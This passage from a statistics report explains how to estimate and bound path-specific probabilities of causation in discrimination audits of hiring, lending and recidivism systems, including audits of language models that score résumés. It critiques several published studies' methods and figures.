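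Counting separately for each combination of covariate values quickly makes the counts small. Five yes/no covariates have 32 combinations, so each combination contains an average of about three comparison-group applicants with gaps.

Kawakami and Tian measure sampling error with the bootstrap. This method randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so some applicants appear several times and others not at all, and repeats the whole calculation on it. After perhaps 1,000 such rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

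The standard large-sample formula for sampling variance gives similar intervals and shows how many records each measure needs. For the hiring example, the results are:

| Measure | Value | 95% margin with 500 applicants per group | Applicants per group for a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total PNS | 0.27 | ±0.059 | 4,300 |
| Direct PNS | 0.15 | ±0.064 | 5,200 |
| Indirect PNS | 0.12 | ±0.038 | 1,800 |

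The direct part is smaller than the total but has a wider margin of error. Most of its error comes from the 100 comparison-group applicants with gaps. They make up a fifth of their group, but the hybrid rate gives them a weight of one half because half of the protected group has gaps. The more a mediator differs between the groups, the more an audit depends on the few people in one group who resemble the other.

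### Intervals of zero width

The formulas replace any negative difference with zero, since a probability can't be negative. This can produce an interval from 0 to 0, which looks like certainty.

Suppose we swap the groups in population B, so that the screen rejects 28% of the protected group and 55% of the comparison group. The attribute now causes 13 rejections in every 100 applicants and prevents 40. The difference inside the formula for the total PNS is −0.27, and with 500 applicants per group its standard error is 0.03. Almost every bootstrap sample gives a negative difference and therefore a PNS of zero, so the bootstrap interval has no width.

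Kawakami and Tian obtained such intervals in their job-training application and interpreted them as a PNS of 0% with 95% confidence. This is correct if monotonicity holds, but the bootstrap measures only sampling error, so it gives the same interval when monotonicity is false, as it is here. An auditor can avoid misleading readers by also reporting the difference before replacing it with zero. An interval around −0.27 would indicate that the attribute lowers the rejection rate on average, though it could still cause many rejections.

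### How many records an audit needs

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, give a general method for choosing how many records to use when estimating bounds on the total PNS, PN and PS from an experiment and ordinary records together. The method does not cover the path-specific parts.

Each bound on the PNS is the largest or smallest of several sums of observed rates. If one sum is clearly the largest or smallest, small errors don't change which one it is, and the bound has the sampling variance of that sum alone. The auditor sets the desired margin equal to 1.96 standard errors and solves for the sample size. In the hiring example without confounding, estimating the lower bound of 0.27 to within 0.05 takes about 690 applicants per group. The upper bound of 0.55 is a single rejection rate, so 380 members of the protected group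 are enough for the same margin. Estimating the lower bound to within 0.01 takes about 17,000 applicants per group.

Estimating PN takes more data when few people in the protected group receive the adverse decision, because the denominator of its bounds is the share of all people who belong to the protected group and were rejected. If that share is 5%, an error of one percentage point in the numerator becomes an error of 20 points in PN.

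In simulations with 20 binary confounders, Cheng and colleagues find that their sample sizes are sufficient and far smaller than those an earlier method required.

The calculation changes when two of the sums are equal. For the total PNS without confounding, the lower bound is the larger of 0 and the difference between the rejection rates. These are equal when the screen rejects both groups at the same rate, which is the result a company would hope to demonstrate. Suppose a screen ignores the attribute and rejects 40% of each group, so the true bound is 0. With 100 applicants per group, chance makes the protected group's rate higher in about half of samples, and the estimate is zero in the rest. Because the estimate is never negative, the errors can't cancel out, and the average estimate is about 0.028. With 10,000 applicants per group, it falls to 0.003.

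Cheng and colleagues point out that the standard bootstrap fails in such cases. They instead add simulated noise to the estimated rates, record how much the bound changes, and build the interval from the spread of these changes. The noise has to shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error does.

The path-specific formulas have the same problem because they also take maxima and minima. The terms tie when the hybrid rate equals one of the groups' rejection rates, which happens if one path has no effect. Kawakami and Tian's bootstrap intervals are therefore least reliable for a path with no effect.

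### Simulations with one mediator

Kawakami and Tian tested their estimators on simulated data in which the attribute, mediator and outcome are all binary. Half of the people have the attribute. The mediator equals 1 with probability $\pi(X)$ and the outcome equals 1 with probability $\pi(X+M)$, where

$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{1+0.5z}}{1+e^{1+0.5z}}.$$

These probabilities are 0.73, 0.82 and 0.88 for $z = 0$, 1 and 2, so the attribute makes little difference and most people receive the adverse outcome whether or not they have it. Over 1,000 simulations at each sample size, the average estimates and 95% intervals were:

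| Measure | True value | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total PNS | 0.074 | 0.083 (0 to 0.228) | 0.075 (0.029 to 0.125) | 0.074 (0.060 to 0.088) |
| Direct PNS | 0.066 | 0.074 (0 to 0.220) | 0.068 (0.021 to 0.116) | 0.067 (0.052 to 0.082) |
| Indirect PNS | 0.008 | 0.009 (0 to 0.046) | 0.007 (0 to 0.017) | 0.008 (0.005 to 0.011) |

With 100 records, the estimated total is too high on average because the estimator sets negative differences to zero. The indirect part, which affects 8 people in 1,000, is distinguishable from zero only with 10,000 records.

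The small samples also limit what an auditor can say about each path's share of the total. The shares are undefined (zero divided by zero) when the estimated total is zero, which happens in about one in six samples of 100 records in this design.

Kawakami and Tian also report simulations of PN and PS. Their PN results fit the simulation design, but their PS results don't. They give a true PS of 0.097 and an average estimate of 0.094 with 10,000 records. Only 20.6% of people without the attribute avoid the adverse outcome, so PS should be $0.075/0.206 = 0.36$. Dividing by 0.794, the share who have that outcome, would give 0.094, so the calculation probably used the wrong denominator.

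A simulation like this can reveal programming errors, bias in small samples and the number of records needed for a given precision, but not whether the assumptions are plausible. The "true" PNS of 0.074 depends on giving each person the same random draw in every hypothetical situation, which makes monotonicity hold. If the simulation instead used a fresh draw for each situation, the records would have the same distribution and the estimates would still converge to 0.075, but the true PNS would be $0.87 \times 0.21 = 0.18$.

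### Chained regressions for two mediators

Counting doesn't work for continuous variables, such as the total length of an applicant's gaps or a score in an automated interview. For two mediators, Kawakami and Tian instead fit three linear regressions in causal order. The regressions predict the first mediator $M$ from the attribute, the second mediator $N$ from the attribute and $M$, and the outcome $Y$ from the attribute, $M$ and $N$. Each regression also includes any covariates.

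To find a hybrid rate, the auditor sets the attribute separately in each regression. For $Y_{0,M_1}$, for example, the auditor first predicts gap length as if the applicant belonged to the protected group. The auditor then predicts the interview score for a member of the comparison group with that gap length, and finally the outcome for a member of the comparison group with that gap length and score.

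The result is the centre of a normal distribution. Its variance combines the unexplained variation in the three regressions:

$$v_Y + b^2 v_N + (a + bk)^2 v_M$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the effects of $M$ and $N$ on the outcome, $k$ is the effect of $M$ on $N$, and each $v$ is the variance of one regression's residuals. The last term combines two effects because unexplained variation in gap length affects the outcome both directly and through the interview score. The hybrid rate is the share of this distribution above the threshold.

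In the main simulation, every coefficient and every noise variance equals 1, and the outcome counts as adverse when it is at least 0. The results for people whose covariate is 0 were:

| Path | True value | 20 records | 100 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to M \to Y$ | 0.158 | 0.163 (0.031 to 0.319) | 0.160 (0.108 to 0.215) | 0.158 (0.153 to 0.164) |
| $X \to M \to N \to Y$ | 0.135 | 0.133 (0.037 to 0.287) | 0.134 (0.096 to 0.180) | 0.134 (0.130 to 0.139) |
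| $X \to N \to Y$ | 0.097 | 0.095 (0.015 to 0.251) | 0.097 (0.059 to 0.144) | 0.097 (0.093 to 0.101) |
| $X \to Y$ | 0.059 | 0.057 (0.003 to 0.153) | 0.059 (0.032 to 0.093) | 0.059 (0.056 to 0.062) |
| Total PNS | 0.449 | 0.447 (0.286 to 0.625) | 0.448 (0.385 to 0.519) | 0.449 (0.443 to 0.455) |

The estimates are accurate with far fewer records than in the one-mediator simulation, partly because the effects are larger and partly because the regressions use the correct model.

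The true values also show how much the order of the paths matters. In this design, all four paths are equally strong because the attribute adds exactly one point to the outcome along each, as in the earlier example with penalty points. Yet the path through the first mediator alone accounts for 35% of the total, and the direct path for 13%. Without the attribute, outcomes are centred on the threshold, where the distribution is densest, so the first added point pushes the most people across it. Each further point pushes fewer people across because fewer are just below the threshold. Kawakami and Tian's definition adds the direct path last, which gives it the smallest share, but it would have the largest if the paths were added in the reverse order.

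An auditor using this definition could therefore report that direct discrimination was a minor part of the total even though the direct path was as strong as any other.

### Paths with no effect

In three further simulations, some of the paths are inactive. In one, the attribute affects the outcome only through $M$ and then $N$, so this path accounts for the whole total of 0.219. With 20 records, the estimates averaged 0.146 for this path and 0.017, 0.021 and 0.034 for the three inactive paths. Sampling error can raise an inactive path's share above zero but can't make it negative, and the excess tends to come from the active path's share. The active path's estimate rose to 0.189 with 100 records and 0.215 with 10,000.

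A small audit is likely to find some discrimination along every path, even one with no effect. The estimate for a path with no effect should shrink towards zero as the number of records grows.

Another simulation has a binary outcome, which is closer to most automated decisions, and uses logistic regression for the last step. The true direct PNS was 0.054. The interval was 0 to 0.95 with 20 records and 0 to 0.159 with 100. With 10,000 records, the estimate was 0.053, with an interval of 0.048 to 0.058.

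### A test that violates a different assumption

Kawakami and Tian also ran a test intended to show what happens when monotonicity fails. They replaced part of the outcome's noise term $U_Y$ with its fourth power, using equal weights for a moderate violation and the fourth power alone for a strong one. The results for the moderate case with 10,000 records were:

| Path | True value | Estimate | 95% interval |
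|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to M \to Y$ | 0.142 | 0.069 | 0.057 to 0.081 |
| $X \to M \to N \to Y$ | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.055 to 0.071 |
| $X \to N \to Y$ | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.050 to 0.062 |
| $X \to Y$ | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.040 to 0.057 |

The estimates add up to 0.236, but the true total is 0.365. The direct path's share appears to be 20%, nearly twice its true value of 11%. None of the intervals contains its true value, and more records would only make them narrower.

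However, the test doesn't violate monotonicity in the sense that matters for the measures. Each person's noise is the same in every hypothetical situation, and the attribute always adds to the outcome, so it never moves anyone in the opposite direction. The error comes from the regressions' assumption that the noise is normally distributed. The fourth power is never negative and is occasionally very large, so the distribution is skewed. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a total of 0.236, which equals the sum of the estimates.

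An auditor can detect non-normal noise by looking at the residuals and can then switch to a more flexible model, but a violation of monotonicity, where an attribute harms some people and helps others, might leave no visible sign in the records. The published simulations don't show how large the error becomes in that case.

### Estimating mediated probabilities of causation

Rubinstein and colleagues take a different approach to estimating their own measures, which describe people who would have both a bad mediator and a bad outcome. Under their assumptions, the indirect probability for people with covariates $c$ depends on four rates:

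$$\psi(c) = \left[1 - \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X=1, M=0, c)}{P(Y=1 \mid X=1, M=1, c)}\right]\left[1 - \frac{P(M=1 \mid X=0, c)}{P(M=1 \mid X=1, c)}\right]$$

The simplest estimate replaces each rate with a sample proportion. In the hiring example with 500 applicants per group, this gives 0.375 with a margin of about ±0.066. The denominators make the estimate unstable when gaps are rare in the protected group or when the screen rejects few of the people who have them.

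With many or continuous covariates, an auditor needs a model for each rate. Rubinstein and colleagues allow machine-learning models, which can capture complicated relationships but tend to converge slowly on the correct answer. Two features of their method compensate for this. First, it estimates a projection, which is the member of a simpler family of curves that comes closest to the true curve relating $\psi$ to the covariates. Second, it is doubly robust, meaning that it adds a correction so that the errors of the separate models affect the estimate largely through their products. Two errors of 0.1, for example, would leave one of about 0.01. Under fairly mild conditions, the final estimate is then as precise as one from a conventional statistical model, and the usual confidence intervals apply.

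Rubinstein and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulation based on the Harvard admissions case, not with real admissions records. They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

Kawakami and Tian reused one of Rubinstein and colleagues' simulation designs to compare the two sets of measures. As the covariate increases, Rubinstein and colleagues' total and indirect probabilities rise and their direct probability falls. The total and indirect PNS instead fall, and the direct PNS hardly changes. Because the two sets of measures describe different people, an auditor who wanted to know which applicants suffer most from indirect discrimination would get opposite answers from the two.

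### Job training and depression

Kawakami and Tian's first application uses JOBS II, a randomised trial with 899 unemployed people. The treatment group attended workshops on job-search skills and on coping with setbacks, and the control group received a booklet of tips. The mediator is participants' confidence in their ability to search for a job, and the outcome is a score for depressive symptoms, with a threshold of 3.

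| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total PNS | 23.8% | 19.0% to 29.3% |
| Direct PNS | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Indirect PNS | 23.8% | 19.0% to 29.3% |
| Controlled direct PNS, confidence fixed at 5 | 7.5% | 0% to 41.7% |

The total PNS is entirely indirect, although Vinokur and Schul reported statistically significant direct and indirect effects in 1997. Kawakami and Tian explain that these findings don't conflict, because a direct PNS of zero means only that the change in confidence alone would have been enough for everyone whose outcome depended on the training. The controlled direct measure has a much wider interval because it uses only participants at one level of confidence.

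The direction of the effect is a more serious problem. As printed, the total PNS is the share of people who would score below 3 without the training and at least 3 with it. If higher scores mean more symptoms, the training made these people depressed, which the paper's monotonicity assumption rules out.

Reversing the direction doesn't resolve the problem, because the paper also reports a total PNS of 57.9% among members of the control group who scored between 1.5 and 2.5. These people were already below the threshold without training, so training can't have brought them below it. The figures would make sense if higher scores meant fewer symptoms, but Kawakami and Tian describe the outcome as a measure of depression. Until someone clears this up, the application illustrates the calculation but isn't useful as evidence about job training.

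### Study time and school grades

The two-mediator method has an application to the grades of 649 pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. Kawakami and Tian compare what they describe as four hours of study a week plus extra paid classes with one hour and no extra classes. The outcome is a final grade of at least 10 out of 20, and the mediators are the grades from the first and second periods of the course. The estimates apply to pupils with the same covariates as the first pupil in the dataset:

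| Path to the final grade | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Through the first-period grade alone | 14.2% | 0% to 29.4% |
| Through the first-period and then the second-period grade | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Through the second-period grade alone | 0.9% | 0% to 6.2% |
| Direct | 0.1% | 0% to 2.3% |
| Total PNS | 15.3% | 0% to 33.0% |

The first-period grade carries 93% of the estimated total, but every interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that more study and extra classes made a difference for any of these pupils. (For the two paths that begin with the first-period grade taken together, the paper prints an interval of 0% to 2.3%. That can't be right, because the estimate is 14.2%.)

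The zero for the path through both grades is hard to believe. In a linear model, the strength of this path is the product of three effects: study on the first grade, the first grade on the second, and the second grade on the final one. The path can have a PNS of zero here only if this product is zero or negative. Studying more raises the first grade in the fitted model, so a zero would mean that a better first grade does not improve the second, or that a better second grade does not improve the final one. Kawakami and Tian defend monotonicity for this dataset by arguing that better grades in each period lead to better grades in the next. Either the fitted model contradicts that argument or the calculation contains an error, so the division between the two paths is not reliable.

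Neither application involves discrimination, and monotonicity is easier to defend for job training or extra study than for a protected attribute.

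## Causal audits of automated decision systems

Based on searches of research preprints, no published audit of an automated decision system appears to report a path-specific PNS, although companies may have used the measure in private audits. Published audits either count the people affected without dividing them among paths, or divide effects among paths but report only averages.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores in LEWIS

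Kawakami and Tian cite an earlier system, LEWIS, as an example of how probabilities of causation can explain automated decisions. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, which is designed to score the features of a model whose inner workings are unknown. For one applicant whom a loan model rejected, LEWIS estimates a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture.

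Each feature gets a necessity score, a sufficiency score and a combined score. LEWIS looks for causes of the favourable decision, while this report's measures look for causes of the adverse one, so the names change places. If the feature is group membership in the hiring example, the scores are:

| LEWIS score | People described | What would change | Measure used here | Population A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
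| Necessity | accepted, comparison group | rejected with the attribute | PS | 0.375 |
| Sufficiency | rejected, protected group | accepted without the attribute | PN | 0.49 |
| Combined | all applicants | both of these | total PNS | 0.27 |

LEWIS needs a causal diagram and a set of the model's inputs and outputs. Without further assumptions it gives bounds on its scores, and under monotonicity it gives exact values. When a feature has more than two values, LEWIS reports the highest score among all pairs of values.

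Galhotra and colleagues tested the system on German credit records, US census data on income, criminal records from Broward County in Florida, and a survey of drug use. The datasets cover 1,000 to 48,000 people. In most tests they explained models they had trained themselves, such as random forests. For the criminal records, they also analysed scores from COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict reoffending.

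Galhotra and colleagues found that additional prior or juvenile offences were more likely to worsen a Black defendant's COMPAS score than a white defendant's, while having fewer offences was more likely to improve a white defendant's score. They take this to confirm that the scores are biased. But the cause in this analysis is the criminal record, and race only defines the two groups they compare, so the result doesn't show how many defendants received a high score because of their race.

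One test of LEWIS used synthetic credit data in which sex and age affected the simulated score only through savings and the applicant's bank account status. Two common explanation methods, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on each input, gave sex and age importance scores close to zero. LEWIS detected their influence, and its importance scores were close to the true values.

For a protected attribute, however, LEWIS gives only a total score, so a lender that used sex directly could get the same score as one that used only savings. Galhotra and colleagues say that they do not separate direct from indirect effects. A path-specific PNS would have assigned all of the influence of sex in the synthetic data to the indirect path.

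Galhotra and colleagues also tested their scores on simulated data that violate monotonicity. They measured the violation as the share of accepted people with the worse value of a feature who would be rejected with the better one. When this share was below 0.25, the estimated scores were within 5% of the true ones, but that result depends on the simulated data. Without confounding, the error in the PNS equals the violation multiplied by the acceptance rate of people with the worse value. In the hiring example, 45% of the protected group pass, so with a violation of 0.25 the true PNS would be 0.38, but the formula would still give 0.27.

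The later paper *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) uses the same three scores for credit rating, together with methods that infer the causal diagram from data.

### Qualifications and proxies in résumé screening

The most detailed path-specific audit, *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), examines language models that score résumés. It divides the mediators between gender or race and the score into qualifications and proxies. An employer may be able to justify using the qualifications, which are education and years of experience. The proxies, names and home states, can disadvantage a group without bearing on the job.

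Real résumé collections rarely record applicants' gender or race, so earlier audits often inserted names or other demographic details into existing résumés. This breaks the natural links between gender, education and experience. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics. A fictional applicant's first name, for example, depends on gender and age, with frequencies taken from government records. Fixed rules then turn each profile into a résumé.

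Four language models scored the text versions from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four models that can read images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant. All of these models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format make 120 cases. The counts below treat an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero:

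| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |

Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

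If a model infers gender or race from a name and then uses it, the resulting effect belongs to the proxy path because it passes through the name. Yu and colleagues instead suggest that inferences from details such as names explain the 49 direct effects. Without a photo, a model can respond to gender only through something written in the résumé, and the rules that generate the résumés use gender only through the listed mediators and background variables. If the analysis captured those mediators fully, the direct effect would be zero.

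Chance can't explain the result, because 80 tests would produce only about four false positives. One likely source is grouping variables with many values into broader categories, which makes the estimates more stable. If the analysis groups first names, whatever a name reveals beyond its group looks like a direct effect. Estimating the direct effect also requires comparing men and women with the same mediator values, and few men have typically female names. An auditor who treated the 49 cases as evidence of a direct effect might look for a rule about gender in a system that responds to names but not to gender itself.

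The study reports differences in average scores. A path-specific PNS would instead measure the share of applicants who miss a shortlist because of their gender. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. An average gap of one point could mean that every woman loses one point, or that one woman in 20 loses 20 points. The number of women who fall below 70 as a result could be very different in the two cases.

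Yu and colleagues estimate the average score for applicants whom the model treats as men but who have the résumés they would have had as women. Kawakami and Tian use the same hybrid case, $Y_{0,M_1}$. Replacing the average score with the share of scores below 70 would give the three rates in Kawakami and Tian's formulas. Those formulas also assume monotonicity, which is hard to defend in the six cases where the paths had opposite effects.

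Separating qualifications from proxies would also require choosing which to change first. Yu and colleagues change the two groups of mediators in both orders and average the results, because either group might influence the other. Kawakami and Tian's method for two mediators uses a single order. A count could also average over both orders, so that an applicant whose rejection comes from qualifications in one order and from proxies in the other would count as half a case for each.

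### Hiring decisions that change

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) audits hiring decisions one at a time. The audit runs each applicant's file once as it stands and once with the protected attributes, or close proxies for them, set to the values of the advantaged groups, while keeping qualifications the same. If the decision changes, the audit flags it.

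The audited program is a logistic regression that Barach trained on US census data to predict high income, as a stand-in for a hiring system. Its inputs include sex, race and whether a person is over 40. It accepts 12.8% of the 14,653 people in the test data. The second run, which uses the neutral values, changes 8.0% of all decisions. It turns rejections into acceptances for only 0.90% of the people tested, or about 130, and acceptances into rejections for 7.1%, which is more than half of those the program had accepted.

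This pattern is odd for an audit that is supposed to give everyone the advantaged group's values. Neutralising the attributes lowers men's scores by 7.5 points on average, even though their sex already has the advantaged value. The drop must come from race or age, or from a baseline other than the one Barach describes. Age is a plausible cause. The audit classes people over 40 as disadvantaged because US law protects them, but a model trained to predict income may well score them higher than younger people. The 8.0% figure therefore doesn't measure harm to disadvantaged applicants.

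The 0.90% figure is close to one part of the direct PNS. It covers people who had a protected attribute, were rejected, and would have passed if the recorded attribute alone had been different. In the hiring example, with two groups of equal size, such people would be 7.5% of all applicants, while the direct PNS is 15% because it also includes members of the comparison group who passed but would have failed with the attribute.

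Barach ranks decisions by how far the score moves between the two runs. Reviewing the top 5% finds 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% for a review that selects people by group. But the two runs already show which rejections would change. Reviewing only those 130 files, less than 1% of decisions, would find every harmed applicant.

Reversing all the flagged decisions raised women's acceptance rate from 7.8% to 44.9% of men's. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education, working hours and type of employer, which are correlated with sex. The audit has no causal model of these features, so it can't show whether sex affected them or whether other factors explain the correlation. An indirect PNS would address this by estimating how many women were rejected because their sex had changed their hours or education.

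Barach ran the same audit on a model trained on the Broward County criminal records, with race as the only protected attribute. 2.7% of decisions changed, and nearly all the changes favoured Black defendants.

### Recidivism scores without access to the program

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, analyse the scores that COMPAS produced. They had records of each defendant's race, sex, age, charge, prior offences and score, but no access to the software. They estimate average direct, indirect and spurious effects, where a spurious effect is a difference due to common causes of the attribute and the score.

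An algorithm first finds the causal diagrams compatible with the statistical dependencies in the data, allowing for hidden common causes. Background knowledge then rules out some arrows, such as one from prior offences to race. For the remaining diagram, a second algorithm repeatedly samples complete causal models that fit the data and calculates the effects in each. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Unlike the bounds in the earlier sections, this interval leaves out extreme models and depends on which models are sampled most often. Rho and colleagues note that the lowest and highest sampled values can approximate worst-case bounds.

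African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to receive a score above 5. The study finds direct and indirect effects of exactly zero and a spurious effect between 23.5 and 27.7 points. The zeros are assumed rather than estimated, because the chosen diagram has no causal path from race to the score. A direct or indirect PNS for race would also have been zero under this diagram, regardless of how the software actually worked.

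This conclusion depends on the diagram being right. In the example that introduces their method, Rho and colleagues draw an arrow from race to prior offences, because biased judges may treat the same conduct more strictly. Their diagram for the real data omits this arrow and links race to the other variables through hidden common causes, which they say might include a defendant's postcode. If race influences where people live, however, the link through postcode is an indirect path, and some of the 25 points should count as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect is unfair in any case.

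The results for age and sex are less certain. The interval for the direct effect of being over 30 runs from −23.5 to 0.1 points in one analysis, and from −0.4 to 9.8 points in another that isn't restricted to one age group. The diagram has no direct path for sex, and the indirect effect of being male is between −5.8 and 17.4 points.

For these attributes, a path-specific PNS could show whether an average effect near zero results from many defendants' scores rising while many others' fall. The sampling method works for any counterfactual probability, so it could produce intervals for the direct and indirect PNS without assuming monotonicity. These intervals might be wide, since even the intervals for the average effects are wide.

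### What running the program reveals

Barach's audit shows the value of being able to run a program, but it uses this access only for the direct path. The same access can also narrow the range for the indirect path, as the earlier bounds for the hiring example showed.

In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) audit simulators that predict how patients respond to treatment. They measure the total probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the share of patients who would do badly under one treatment but not under another. In their model, treatment affects a patient's intermediate health state, which in turn affects the final outcome. Even perfect knowledge of all the rates would not determine which intermediate state a patient would have reached under the other treatment, or how the same patient would have fared in each state. In one example, with three equally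 likely states and a 50% risk of a bad outcome in each, the share of patients harmed could be anything from zero to one third.

An auditor can run a deterministic program on every combination of protected attribute and mediator values to see what it would decide for the same applicant. The only unknown is then the mediator value the applicant would have had in the other group.

In population A, 55 of every 100 members of the protected group are rejected. Their files contain their actual gap status, so the auditor runs each one as a member of the comparison group, first with that gap status and then with the other. The results divide the 55 applicants as follows:

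| Decision with actual gap status | Decision with the other gap status | Applicants | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | 10 | direct case |
| accepted | rejected | 5 | direct case, unless the attribute prevented a gap |
| rejected | accepted | 20 | indirect case if the attribute caused the gap, otherwise not a case |
| rejected | rejected | 20 | not a case |

The program runs settle 30 of the 55 rejections without any statistical assumption. The other 25 depend on whether the attribute changed the applicant's gap status.

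Information about the gaps then narrows the totals. The next table gives the number of cases for every 100 members of the protected group:

| What the auditor has | Direct cases | Indirect cases |
|---|---|---|
| Records only, assuming gaps are independent of the rest of the application | 3 to 35 | 6 to 34 |
| Program runs only | 10 to 15 | 0 to 20 |
| Program runs, and the attribute never prevents a gap | 15 | 0 to 20 |
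| Program runs, gap rates in both groups, and independence | 13 to 15 | 12 to 20 |
| All of these | 15 | 12 |

The third row is the most useful for an auditor who suspects direct discrimination. If the attribute never prevents a gap, the number of direct cases is exact, even if some hidden factor affects both gaps and the rest of the application.

The indirect part needs more assumptions. In the comparison group, 20% of applicants have gaps. If nothing confounds group membership and gaps, 20 of every 100 members of the protected group would have had gaps if they had belonged to the comparison group. The protected group has 50 people with gaps, so the attribute must have caused the gaps of at least 30 of them. Independence means that these 30 are spread evenly across the ranks, so at least 60% of the 20 possible indirect cases are real, which gives the lower limit of 12.

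The same method works for a mediator with more values, but it requires more runs. If the screen sorted gaps into ten lengths, each applicant would need 20 runs. The unknown would be how the lengths in one group match up with those in the other. Under independence, the number of cases is a linear function of this matching, so linear programming can find the lowest and highest possible numbers of cases.

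As with the earlier program runs, the method requires that the attribute not affect the program's other inputs. If the program is partly random, as language models often are, the auditor also has to hold its random numbers fixed or average the results of many runs.

### When the attribute is not an input

Many companies remove gender and race from the data their programs use. Suppose the hiring screen doesn't receive the applicant's group and applies the comparison group's cut-offs to everyone, 20 for applicants without a gap and 60 for those with one. It now rejects 40 of every 100 members of the protected group. The direct PNS is zero by construction because there is no recorded gender to change.

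The auditor can still rerun each file with the gap status reversed. Of the 40 rejected applicants, 20 would pass without their gap and 20 would fail either way. Based on these runs alone, the number of indirect cases could be anywhere from 0 to 20, the same range as before. Further runs can't narrow this range because the program contains no information about why an applicant has a gap.

The runs rule out half of the rejected applicants when there is one mediator, but they may rule out almost no one when the mediator is a whole résumé. Gender could have influenced an applicant's name, degree, employers, hours and choice of words, and almost any rejected applicant would pass with a sufficiently different résumé. The auditor can't tell whether gender made the difference without knowing which résumé the applicant would have had if their gender were different.

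If a résumé passes with a man's name and fails with a woman's, with nothing else changed, the program is responding to a proxy for gender. An auditor could use this test to check the proxy effects in *PopResume*, but it would not detect any influence of gender through education or experience.

### Steps of a feasible audit

An audit that reports a path-specific PNS would start with a causal graph of the attribute, the mediators, the decision and their common causes. The COMPAS study shows that leaving out one arrow can fix the answer at zero. Rho and colleagues' method accepts several candidate graphs and combines their results in a single interval. An auditor would do better to report each graph's results separately, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on a disputed arrow.

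The auditor then classifies the paths as permitted or forbidden before calculating any results. Yu and colleagues stress that their division into qualifications and proxies is only one possibility and may vary between jurisdictions and industries. The auditor must also state which hybrid case divides the applicants whom both paths affect.

The data should include the attribute, the mediators and the decision for every applicant, including those the program rejected. To run the program, the auditor also needs the complete input files and the exact version that made the decisions. If applicants never stated their gender or race, the auditor can use a synthetic population like *PopResume* instead. The result then describes how the program would treat that population, not how many real applicants it rejected because of the attribute.

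The bounds come next, starting with those from the program runs and adding one assumption at a time, as in the table for population A. A reader who rejects an assumption can then go back to the previous row. Qi and Xiong's audit protocol usefully requires a label on every range, stating whether it is the narrowest possible or only a valid outer limit. A wide outer limit may reflect a weak method, but if a wide range is the narrowest possible, only new data or assumptions can narrow it.

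The auditor then tests how much the results depend on assumptions that no data can confirm. For this test, Qi and Xiong let the intermediate state depend on a patient's other characteristics, provided that no event's probability differs by more than $\rho$ from its value under independence. In their three-state example, increasing $\rho$ raises the upper limit on harm by half as much, until the limit reaches one half.

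The same calculation works for the hiring example. Suppose the auditor has the program runs and the gap rates, and knows that the attribute never prevents a gap. Then the direct figure stays at 15 in every 100 members of the protected group, whatever the value of $\rho$. The indirect figure is 12 if gaps are independent of the rest of the application. With $\rho = 0.05$ it lies between 9.5 and 14.5, and with $\rho = 0.24$ it could be zero. Qi and Xiong also allow for a treatment that affects the outcome without changing the intermediate state. An auditor who can run the program doesn't need this allowance, because the runs measure the direct path.

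An audit report should give the number of people harmed along each path, the number who benefit, and the group each figure describes. Barach's 8.0% shows why a single count of changed decisions can mislead. The report should also include results that add nothing new. Qi and Xiong, for example, state that their method gave no narrower bounds than a simpler one on two public simulators.

If the audit has to reach a verdict, *PC-Fairness* (2019) offers a suitable rule, which is to compute bounds on average path-specific effects and compare them with a threshold. A system is fair if the whole range lies within the threshold and unfair if the whole range lies beyond it. Otherwise the verdict is undetermined. With a threshold of 10 cases per 100 members of the protected group, the hiring screen's direct path would fail, with 15. The indirect path would also fail under independence, with 12, but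 with $\rho = 0.05$ its range of 9.5 to 14.5 includes the threshold, so the verdict would be undetermined. Records of why applicants had gaps could then settle the verdict, for example by showing whether the long illnesses that caused some gaps also weakened the rest of the application.

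## Test cases: what the measure says about individual refusals

The PNS counts people whose decision would have been different without the attribute. It leaves out people who would have been refused anyway, even when their refusal looks plainly discriminatory. Philosophers and computer scientists test definitions of causation on small invented cases where most people agree on the verdict, and some of these cases illustrate this omission.

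### A bank that refuses all women

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes the Old Boys' Club Bank, which refuses all women and checks credit only for men. Alice has bad credit, and the bank refuses her because she is a woman. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her for bad credit.

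Let $X = 1$ for women, $M = 1$ for applicants who failed a credit check, and $Y = 1$ for refusal. The bank's rules are fully known, so all of Alice's potential outcomes are too:

| Potential outcome | Gender | Failed a check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_1$ | woman | no | refusal |
| $Y_0$ | man | yes | refusal |
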